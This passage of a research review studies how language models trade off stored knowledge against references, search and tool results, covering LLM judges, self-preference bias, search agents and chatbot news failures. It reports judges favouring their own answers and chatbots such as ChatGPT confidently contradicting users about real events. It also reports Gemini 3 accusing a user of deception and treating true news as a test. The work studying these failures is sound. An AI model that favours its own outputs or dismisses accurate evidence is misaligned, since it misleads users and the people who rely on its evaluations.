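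GPT-4o had read the references correctly. When the researchers asked it to reason before giving a verdict, the drop on SciQ grew to 66.2 points. They read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had openly overruled the reference in all 50. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. With plausible swaps, reasoning made GPT-4o follow the reference more closely. On PopQA, for example, the drop shrank from 10.9 points to 2.3.

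### When a judge should overrule the reference

GPT-4o was right about Shere Khan, so its verdict broke the instructions but isn't evidence of over-trust. Someone who found Bing Russell in an answer key would suspect a clerical error and might reasonably stop relying on the key. Experiments that show a model false documents have the same problem, because relying on memory is often the right response.

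Real reference answers also have faults. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that were labeled wrong based on the references but that human annotators judged correct. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. A judge that used outside knowledge would have scored these answers more fairly.

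But most of the faults in that study's references were omissions of acceptable answers. As a result, judging 624 answers by the reference alone was too strict 66 times and too lenient 5 times. An answer that matched the reference was rarely wrong, so with ordinary references GPT-4o would seldom be justified in rejecting a matching answer, which is its typical failure on SciQ.

It may also be uncommon for a judge to override an ordinary reference with its own knowledge. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer that was correct under another reading of an ambiguous question about *The Cat in the Hat*. Like Sun and colleagues' toothache example, this single case shows that a judge can do this but not how often it does.

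### A control with references that the judge believes

Judges might grade poorly against a swapped reference because it is unusual, whatever they believe. To test this, Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then used the judge's answer as the new reference. NQ-Open had between 118 and 453 such questions per judge. Accuracy was almost the same with the original and swapped references, so the judges could grade against a swapped reference when they agreed with it.

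The control also provides evidence against over-trust, and it comes much closer to testing for it than the random swaps do. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, so a judge that graded by its own beliefs should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. The judge did about equally well with both, so it seems to have followed the reference where its own answer was wrong and the reference was right.

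The judges' answers may not have been stable, though, and some were hardly wrong. When asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference answer was "separationism". A stronger test would use false answers that a judge gives consistently over many runs.

The other comparisons suggest that judges are more likely to reject a false reference when they have stronger evidence against it. Accuracy fell less with plausible swaps than with random ones. It fell more when the false reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. A judge probably has enough information about Johnson's films to rule him out, but may have none about the obscure person.

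On FreshQA, accuracy fell least for facts that change quickly. A judge trained on data that names Ana Ruiz as director of the port of Ellery might therefore accept a reference answer that names Tomas Lind instead more readily than one that gives a new boiling point for water. But Lee and colleagues used false references rather than true updates, so this is an inference.

### Whether larger judges do better

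Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it seemed to make it worse. With random swaps on SciQ, accuracy fell by 42.3 points for the 7B model, 49.3 for the 32B model and 57.6 for the 72B model. Larger models know more science, so they have more knowledge that can conflict with a false reference.

GPT-5's result limits this conclusion. The model could answer most of the same questions correctly from its parametric knowledge, yet it lost only 2.3 points on them and no more than 2.8 on any of the four collections. A judge can therefore have extensive parametric knowledge and still follow a reference that contradicts it. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the failure was already avoidable by then.

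Training to reason is one possible cause of the improvement. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still lost 40.0 points, only slightly fewer than the ordinary version, and asking GPT-4o to reason made its accuracy worse, so writing out reasoning is evidently not enough. Larger reasoning models may be better at separating what is true from what the instructions ask, but the study did not test that separately.

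### What early measurements of self-preference missed

Early studies of judges grading their own work used much less careful comparisons. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges with human voters, but the results were inconclusive. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges could recognize their own news summaries and favored them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. This suggested that a judge might favor a text because it recognized it as its own.

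A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. They had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers define answer rank bias as follows:

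bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

A judge's bias is the number of places higher it ranks its own answers than the other judges do on average. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is 2. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B, 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.22 on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, but still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

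The judges showed the bias even when they were not told who had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Chae and colleagues found that labels misstating authorship can change scores, but labels cannot explain a bias that appears without them.

However, the measure does not check answers against a standard of medical truth, and the planned review by doctors was still incomplete. Suppose a model has learned that a blood test is essential in a particular case. It will probably recommend the test in its own answer and rank answers that omit it lower. It will then rank its own answer higher than the other judges do, even though it would have ranked another model's answer just as highly for recommending the test. Human doctors ranking their own answers among their colleagues' might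 show a similar bias, since they would also write and grade by the same opinions. A bias of 1.22 places could therefore reflect consistent medical views, a preference for a certain style, or favouritism towards one's own work.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Questions with verifiable answers allow a better test, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one has made a mistake. But the judge may only have been guessing, so Roytburg and colleagues use other models' wrong answers as a control.

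They start with a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival model answered correctly. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own. They then substitute a wrong answer from a third model and repeat the comparison against the same correct answer. The effect of self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

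Δ = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for third model's wrong answer)

A judge that can't tell which answer is right would vote for its own about half the time. Earlier studies would count that 50% as self-preference, but Δ would be zero. The table shows results for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU as percentages, with differences in percentage points. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

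| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2 | 42.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |

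Roytburg and colleagues report that, across 37,448 comparisons in four reproduced studies, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The remaining 10.4% is preference beyond what the judges showed for other models' wrong answers.

The average matches the unweighted mean of the percentage reductions in the 50 experiments that did not involve news summaries, but those reductions varied widely. Some exceeded 100%, because the judge favoured the other model's wrong answer over its own, and these offset cases in which much of the effect remained. The reduction was 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and 47% for Gemma-2-9B on a set of open-ended requests. The average therefore doesn't mean that a typical judge keeps about a tenth of its apparent bias.

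About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect after the correction. On MMLU, the effect remained in seven of eleven judges, and in the Qwen2.5 family it grew steadily with model size. On a set of math problems, it remained in only two of eleven judges, both large Qwen models that had answered fewer than 25 problems incorrectly. Roytburg and colleagues suggest the effect on MMLU may come from styles of persuasion that models pick up in later training.

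The correction reversed the result for news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for losing summaries by other models. In this part of the study, a summary lost if GPT-5 judged its rival better, whether by a little or a lot. The losing summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the early finding but doesn't show that judges are biased against their own summaries.

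Asking judges to reason before voting had no consistent effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected difference rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on the mathematics problems but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on MMLU.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

A judge that compares two answers has to weigh many qualities at once. In rubric-based grading, it decides whether an answer meets one criterion at a time, which might seem to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a computer can check. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, and the same models then predicted whether each program would pass each of the problem's tests. The researchers ran the tests to find out, and compared two error rates:

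ratio = share of its own failed tests that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failed tests that it passes

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%) but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, a ratio of about 20, where 1 means no self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 29.7% of its own and 16.6% of the others', a ratio of 1.8. But Qwen3-235B was slightly stricter with its own programs than with those of unrelated models, and Gemma 3 12B showed practically no difference.

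GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it is an accurate judge. It rarely passed other models' failures, which made the denominator very small. The difference between 38.0% and 1.9% is still large, but a good programmer's failures may be harder to spot than a poor one's. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest group, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

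They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. The difficulty of the tests therefore doesn't account for the whole effect.

The evidence is less precise than it appears from the number of tests. Each problem had about 32 tests, and one mistake can make a program fail many of them. GPT-5's 337 failures may therefore come from a small number of programs, but the published confidence intervals treat each failed test as independent. A few programs that GPT-5 persistently misunderstood could strongly affect its ratio.

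On a second benchmark, which checked instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and just two judges showed a statistically significant effect. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but it had failed only 32 instructions, too few for a reliable estimate. More reasoning effort didn't help either judge tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 1.0 at its default setting to 1.6 with high reasoning.

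Self-preference also appeared in medical conversations, where many criteria required judgment. GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. But two Llama models were stricter with their own errors than with those of unrelated models. The panel's majority vote was the standard, so these figures measure disagreement with other models rather than known errors.

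### How shared beliefs can look like favouritism

A judge that believes something false should favour any answer that repeats it, whoever wrote the answer. Its own wrong answers usually repeat its false beliefs, while other models' wrong answers do so less often. This alone can make the judge favour its own wrong answers over other models', which looks like self-preference.

Suppose, for example, that a judge votes for a wrong answer 60% of the time if it believes the answer and 30% of the time if it doesn't. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, its own wrong answer is the one it believes. If other models' errors are spread evenly over the three options, a third of them will match that belief. The judge will then vote for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time:

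(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 40%

The 20-point gap is about as large as Qwen2.5-72B's on MMLU, although authorship has no effect on the invented judge's judgments. The gap would also appear after the correction by Roytburg and colleagues, because their main comparison requires both answers to be wrong but not to contain the same error.

Two results fit this explanation. The corrected effect was more common on MMLU, where models often answer from stored facts, than in mathematics, where a wrong answer may come from a calculation error. It also grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, and larger models probably store more definite answers, including false ones. But these are only patterns across different question sets and models, and a consistent writing style could also produce them.

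Lee and colleagues' study gives a clearer sign that what an answer states can matter more than who wrote it. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, including false ones that it was instructed to write and that didn't express its beliefs. When it graded the false SciQ answers from the random swaps, it rejected 86% of them, even though the wording was its own and the references matched the answers.

Judges also favour related models, which often share training data and may share mistakes. In the coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B marked as passed about 20% of the tests it had failed itself, but about 30% of those GPT-5 had failed. A preference for its own work would not explain why it was more lenient with GPT-5. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, about as much as they favoured their own answers, though the family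 average includes each judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that judges also favour functionally similar models.

The most direct test of the explanation is an additional check by Roytburg and colleagues, who kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. The two answers therefore differed in reasoning and wording but not in conclusion. If belief in the conclusion were the whole explanation, the difference should disappear. Averaged over mathematics, coding and MMLU, it was near or below zero for eight of eleven judges but remained for three: Llama-3.3-70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5-32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9).

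These three judges were also the only ones with clear effects when the researchers averaged the same three sets of questions with all substitutes, so matching the error didn't remove the effect for any judge that clearly had one. This counts against shared conclusions as the full explanation, though the check used fewer answers and its results combine MMLU with tasks that depend less on stored facts. The three judges may have rated their own reasoning higher because it contained steps they would generate again, which is still a kind of shared belief. They may also have favoured their own wording.

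GPT-5's coding result has no similar check. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it might misread it again when grading and miss the resulting error, yet notice an unrelated bug in Claude's program. Matching programs by failed test controls for the test's difficulty but not for the misunderstanding behind the failure. Shared misunderstandings are an inferred explanation for GPT-5's leniency, and testing it would require programs by other models that contain the same mistake.

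Pombal and colleagues tested some other explanations. Among nine open models, self-preference in coding remained when the researchers compared programs that the judges found similarly predictable, as measured by perplexity. It was also stronger for programs that a judge identified as its own (a ratio of 1.9) than for those it didn't (0.7). Recognition might cause the leniency, or a judge may be more likely to recognize programs that follow its usual approach, which are also more likely to contain its usual mistakes.

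To separate these causes, researchers would need answers that vary in both authorship and content. For each false belief that a judge holds consistently, they could give it three answers rewritten in the same style: its own wrong answer, another model's answer with the same error, and another model's answer with a different error. If the judge favored the same error from either author, that would point to belief. Any further preference for its own answer would point to something about authorship. Adding a correct reference would also test whether the reference corrects the judge's grading.

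The usual remedy is a majority vote among different judges, but its effect depends on the cause of the bias. In the coding experiment, a panel of five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4. But on tests that every model's program failed, the judges still agreed with one another somewhat more than chance would predict. Every "pass" verdict on those tests was wrong, so the judges were partly making the same mistakes. A vote can cancel each judge's preference for its own work, but not a factual error that most of the judges share. Without a reference answer, five judges that all learned in training that Ruiz was director of the port would reject an answer naming Lind, whichever model wrote it.

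## Experiments with search and other tools

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose what the model would read. A model with a search tool can choose whether to answer from memory or search, and whether to accept or reject the results. Over-trust in parametric knowledge could make it skip a search it needs or reject a correct result. But a model may also skip a search because it wasn't trained to search routinely.

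### Answering without a search

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that write their own queries. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, usually on the final answer alone, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined agents they had trained this way from two sizes of Qwen2.5. They counted three faults: answering without any search, repeating a query, and writing a query that the tool couldn't use. About 23% of the smaller agent's runs had at least one fault, so it answered from memory alone in at most 23% of them.

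However, they counted every answer without a search as a fault and did not test whether the question required a search. They prompted the agent to search if it lacked some knowledge and otherwise let it answer directly, so an agent that had the knowledge was following instructions when it skipped the search. Some of the supporting evidence also follows from the definitions. A third of the smaller agent's failures to retrieve the right answer involved one of the faults, but a run without a search retrieves nothing, so it always counts as a retrieval failure.

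The study is also a poor test of outdated knowledge because its search tool used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, whereas Qwen2.5 came out in 2024. For a fact that changed in 2021, the agent's memory could be right and the search result out of date. Two later studies of how agents learn to search, *MetaRAG* and *SAAS*, used the same copy, so none of the three shows how often agents answer from memory when a question needs current information.

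Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, used the model's own view of whether it needed to search. At each step they asked it separately whether it could answer the question confidently, and compared the probabilities of the two replies:

b = P(Yes) − P(No)

In their terms, a model under-searches if it answers when b is negative, and over-searches if it searches when b is positive. This measures whether a model's searching matches its confidence, but it can't detect over-trust. A model that is wrongly confident in an outdated name will reply "Yes" and answer without searching, which counts as consistent behaviour.

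Qi and colleagues gave complete runs and the correct answers to another model, GLM-5.1, which judged whether the agent should have searched again before answering. It found under-searching in 35.6% of runs by an agent trained with an earlier method and 30.1% of runs by one trained with the new method from Qi and colleagues. These rates include runs in which the agent searched but stopped too soon, so they don't measure how often agents answered from memory. In one of the study's examples, an agent found that a band's guitarist was Vivian Campbell and then gave Campbell's nationality as the band's. This was a hasty inference from the search results and didn't require trust in a stored fact.

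### Searching as a reflex

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found the opposite problem, despite using the same two Qwen2.5 models and the same sources of training questions as Wang and colleagues. When they rewarded only the final answer, the agent was searching in almost every run within 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of all searches came after the agent had already found enough evidence. The reward did not penalize searching, which sometimes helped, so training did not discourage unnecessary searches.

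They then used an experiment to decide which questions needed a search. During training, the model attempted each question four times with search disabled and four times with it enabled:

- A search is unnecessary if at least two of the attempts without it succeed.
- A search is necessary if all the attempts without it fail and at least one with it succeeds.
- Any other result leaves the matter open.

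In tests on three models, agents trained on final answers alone searched on every question they could have answered from memory. Penalising only the unneeded searches reduced the share of these questions on which they searched to 46% to 61%. It also cut total searches by 43% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. With a fixed penalty for every search, the agent also gave up searches it needed, and training collapsed.

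Tang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, the training method Wang and colleagues had studied. The larger Search-R1 agent searched on 83% of the questions it could have answered from memory and skipped the search on the other 17%. Wang and colleagues would have counted all those skipped searches as faults, although memory was enough. The remaining difference between the studies probably comes from details of training, such as whether a partly correct answer earns a partial reward. How often an agent searches is therefore weak evidence of how much it trusts its memory.

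Some agents keep searching even when they recognise that the tool is useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question and replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right, so it was underusing what it knew. The basic prompt did not mention the limit on actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong. Adding both made the smaller models answer more often, but mostly with their last action.

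There is a little evidence that larger models over-trust their memory. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 on search and coding tasks in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*. They observed that the largest model sometimes answered from memory when it had tools available, while smaller ones relied on tools more and checked their work. But they don't report how often this happened, and they were looking at tasks that the largest model had failed and a smaller one had solved. The largest model was still the most accurate overall, so its reliance on memory may usually have been justified.

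### Believing what a tool returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents accept false tool results. They gave 14 models three tasks, each with its own tool, and altered only the part of the tool's output that mattered to the answer.

The web search experiment used 418 questions from FreshQA, about two thirds of which have answers that change over time. The models wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. In the main condition, the false answer was plausible, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz in place of the current chancellor. In two other conditions, it was unrelated ("11") or invented ("Teslan Fengrave").

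The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that the agent delegates work to. In this experiment, the sub-agent summarised papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one of the main claims in its summary. For example, the altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer described the network as using convolution instead of attention.

The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number o that it printed by a factor r, and reversed the sign in half of the problems:

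o′ = ±(o × r) or ±(o ÷ r), where r = 1 + p/100

In the main condition, p was between 1 and 100. With p at 20, a correct result of 250 could become 300 or −208.333.

The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer repeated false content that a tool had returned. This rate can be high because the model couldn't answer the question without the tool and so had little basis for rejecting the false content. The override rate avoids this problem by counting only items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives average percentages for the main condition.

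| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate matters most for web search, because some of the plausible false answers used to be true. A model that answers "Olaf Scholz" may be relying on the search result, or it may be giving an outdated name that it would have given anyway. If it named the current chancellor without the tool, the search result must have changed its answer. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

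Models were better at rejecting false answers that were the wrong kind for the question. They adopted 12.6% of the unrelated answers from web search but 36.9% of the invented ones, which were more often the right kind. On a subset of the questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted about half of the plausible false answers and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

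Changing an answer after a search is often reasonable, and here further searches would seem to confirm the false answer, because each question had only one. Trusting code execution is also reasonable, since real tools almost never get arithmetic wrong. But the models responded to more than the number itself. When six of them received the same false numbers from the user instead of the tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models' access to tools also differed between the two versions, so the source of the number may not fully explain the drop.

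The models' reasoning often identified the problem. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in arithmetic runs that ended with the false number. It mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, respectively, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user.

### Instructions about unreliable tools

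Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six of the models: to compare tool results with their own knowledge and the demands of the task, to check conflicting results by using tools again, and to report conflicts and explain their answers. The table shows, in percent, average accuracy when the tool returned correct results and the average rate at which the models adopted false ones.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: adoption |
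|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Compare | 90.9 | 67.6 | 63.7 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Check again | 94.2 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts | 93.3 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 38.0 | 38.6 |

With code execution, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. For search and the sub-agent, telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results the most, but it also made models less accurate when the results were correct. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a model to resist false assertions. Telling models to check again did not reduce their accuracy on correct results, but they still adopted 70% of the false search results. Reliability labels helped only slightly, as models adopted 70.3% of false search results labeled low reliability and 74.9% of those labeled high.

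The first row also tests over-trust, because it shows how the models responded to true corrections. These six models answered about 53% of the FreshQA questions correctly without tools and 94.2% with correct search results. If both figures cover the same questions, searching fixed at least 87% of the wrong answers. Some of the remaining errors may have come from misreading pages rather than from keeping a stored answer. So once these models had searched, they seldom kept a wrong answer because they trusted their memory, and they were much more likely to give up a correct answer because of a false result.

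### Relying on an old search result

An agent can also give an outdated answer by relying on something it looked up earlier. If it checks which seats are available on a flight at 10 a.m. and the user asks again at 3 p.m., the earlier result is still in the conversation but may no longer be true. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "temporal blindness" for the failure to account for the time that passes between messages.

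They built 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from published regulations to stock markets. Each conversation ended with a question that an earlier tool result could answer, and came in three versions with different amounts of time before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored each model as follows:

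score = ½ × (share of "use the tool" cases in which it did + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did)

A model that always used the tool again would get ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, models scored close to 50%, largely because the three versions of each conversation were identical and the models couldn't tell how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, models had this information in the context, but none scored above 65%. Prompting helped most models only a little, while training on examples from the collection was more promising.

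This failure produces stale answers without over-trust in parametric knowledge. The number of free seats was never in the weights, so the agent is trusting its context too much. An instruction to prefer the context over memory would not help, because the context itself is out of date. The scores also include the opposite mistake, where an agent repeats a lookup even though the result could hardly have changed. The scores are based on what people preferred, so they don't show how often the earlier result had become false.

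### Telling false confidence from a missing habit

In the search test, a model that names Ana Ruiz as director of the port of Ellery without searching may be confident in that name or may lack the habit of searching. The same is true of public chatbots that answered questions about breaking news without searching.

Of the designs in these studies, Qi and colleagues' question about whether the model can answer confidently best separates the two explanations, provided that the researcher asks it before the first search. If the model answers yes and then gives Ruiz's name, the response reflects confidence in its own knowledge. If it answers no but gives a name anyway, its failure to act on that uncertainty points to its training. Counting searches, as Wang and colleagues did, would not distinguish these cases.

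Unlike this question, the comparison by Tang and colleagues tests whether the model's confidence is misplaced. If the model names Ruiz in every run with search disabled but Tomas Lind in runs with search enabled, it needed to search. Neither study reports how often agents said they could answer and skipped a search they needed.

Even then, a model's stated confidence may not determine its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they kept searching. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. A researcher therefore still needs the control from the search test, a question about a port the model has never encountered, to check that the model searches at all.

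## Failures observed in public chatbots and coding assistants

Public chatbots have named a dead pope as the current one, described a past election as upcoming, and denied a military raid hours after it happened. These outdated answers from ordinary use are harder to interpret than experiments because a chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, a search tool and sometimes separate software that controls when to search. Users normally see only the answer, so they often can't tell whether the model had the correct fact in its context.

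### Gemini 3 and the current year

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025. The model denied that the year was 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Its training data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet connection, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains. It dismissed Karpathy's evidence as fake and accused him of trying to trick it. It changed its answer after a single Google search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, which draws on Karpathy's account. Gemini apologised and reported "a massive case of temporal shock".

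Ignorance explains why Gemini knew nothing about the events of 2025. Its distrust of the evidence was also defensible, because a model without a search tool can't check a screenshot, and people do try to deceive chatbots. But a reason to doubt evidence for 2025 is not a reason to believe that the year is 2024. Probability theory gives the effect of evidence on the odds:

odds of 2025 or later, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | 2025 or later) / P(evidence | 2024)

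If someone could have faked the screenshots just as easily in 2024, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. But those odds should have favoured 2025 from the start, because nobody can use a model before its training data ends, and people keep using models for months after their release. A model with data through 2024 should therefore assign a higher probability to 2025 or later than to 2024, even without evidence. Doubting the screenshots was reasonable, but Gemini over-trusted its training data by treating the end of that data as the present.

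The search showed that evidence could correct Gemini, which stopped claiming the year was 2024 once it had a source that Karpathy could not easily have faked.

However, search did not always remove the doubt. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published parts of the chatbot's displayed reasoning. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described 2026 search results mentioning a second Trump term as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked for the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both existed. On a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, Gemini concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that it was probably being tested. It treated the current date, which was stated in the prompt, as further evidence of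 this.

Ignorance can't explain this reasoning, because the date and the news were both in the context. But over-trust concerns a model's answers, and the user found that Gemini's were nearly always reasonable. Gemini followed results it had doubted, as did the models that Yang and colleagues tested with false tool results, but the results Gemini followed were true.

The doubt still delayed Gemini's answers to simple questions, because it built hypothetical scenarios first. In one case, the doubt could have changed the answer. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered treating the question as a request for predictions and looked up scheduled events, which are a poor guide to what has surprised people.

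One reader of the excerpts suggested that the suspicion might be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. These attacks can try to convince a model of strange things about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might also resist strange things that are true. The excerpts aren't enough to confirm this or to show how common the problem was. It appeared on the first question the user tried as a test, which suggests that it wasn't rare, but the user was looking for it and didn't say how many questions Gemini reasoned about normally.

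### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas early on January 3, 2026. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes a test in which the magazine asked four AI services, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. The testers used the free, default versions because those are what most people use, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

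In response to a question about news involving Maduro, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Claude mentioned its training cutoff and then searched for the news. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's Gemini also avoided the mistake.

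WIRED called such answers expected behaviour for models whose training data ends before the event, and the version of ChatGPT it tested had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

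This comparison rests on one answer from each date. Chance could have produced the difference, or OpenAI could have changed how the service handled questions about Venezuela after the publicity. In either case, the training cutoff alone doesn't explain the denial, because ChatGPT had the same cutoff on both days. Claude found the news on the first morning, so it was possible to find by then.

The January 5 answer is also a rough control for the search test, because it shows that ChatGPT could search for this kind of news. But the model may not have decided whether to search. According to CJR, live searches are expensive and slow, so services use automated routing systems to decide which questions need them, and companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its service had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power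 to it. If separate software withheld the search, its absence isn't evidence of how much the model trusted its memory.

The wording of the denial is better evidence of over-trust. Even without a search, ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024. With no information about the previous fifteen months, it had no basis for ruling out a raid that happened that morning. Perplexity's answer was little better. The Tow Center calls it technically accurate because it gave Maduro's position "as of late 2025", but the answer also stated, without any date limit, that no invasion leading to Maduro's capture had taken place.

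The user's question was only weak evidence of an invasion, because people also ask about things that never happened. In August 2026, NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. A chatbot that accepted every user's premise would have passed WIRED's test but failed this one. To pass both, a chatbot would have to search before agreeing with or contradicting the user.

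### What shared conversations can show

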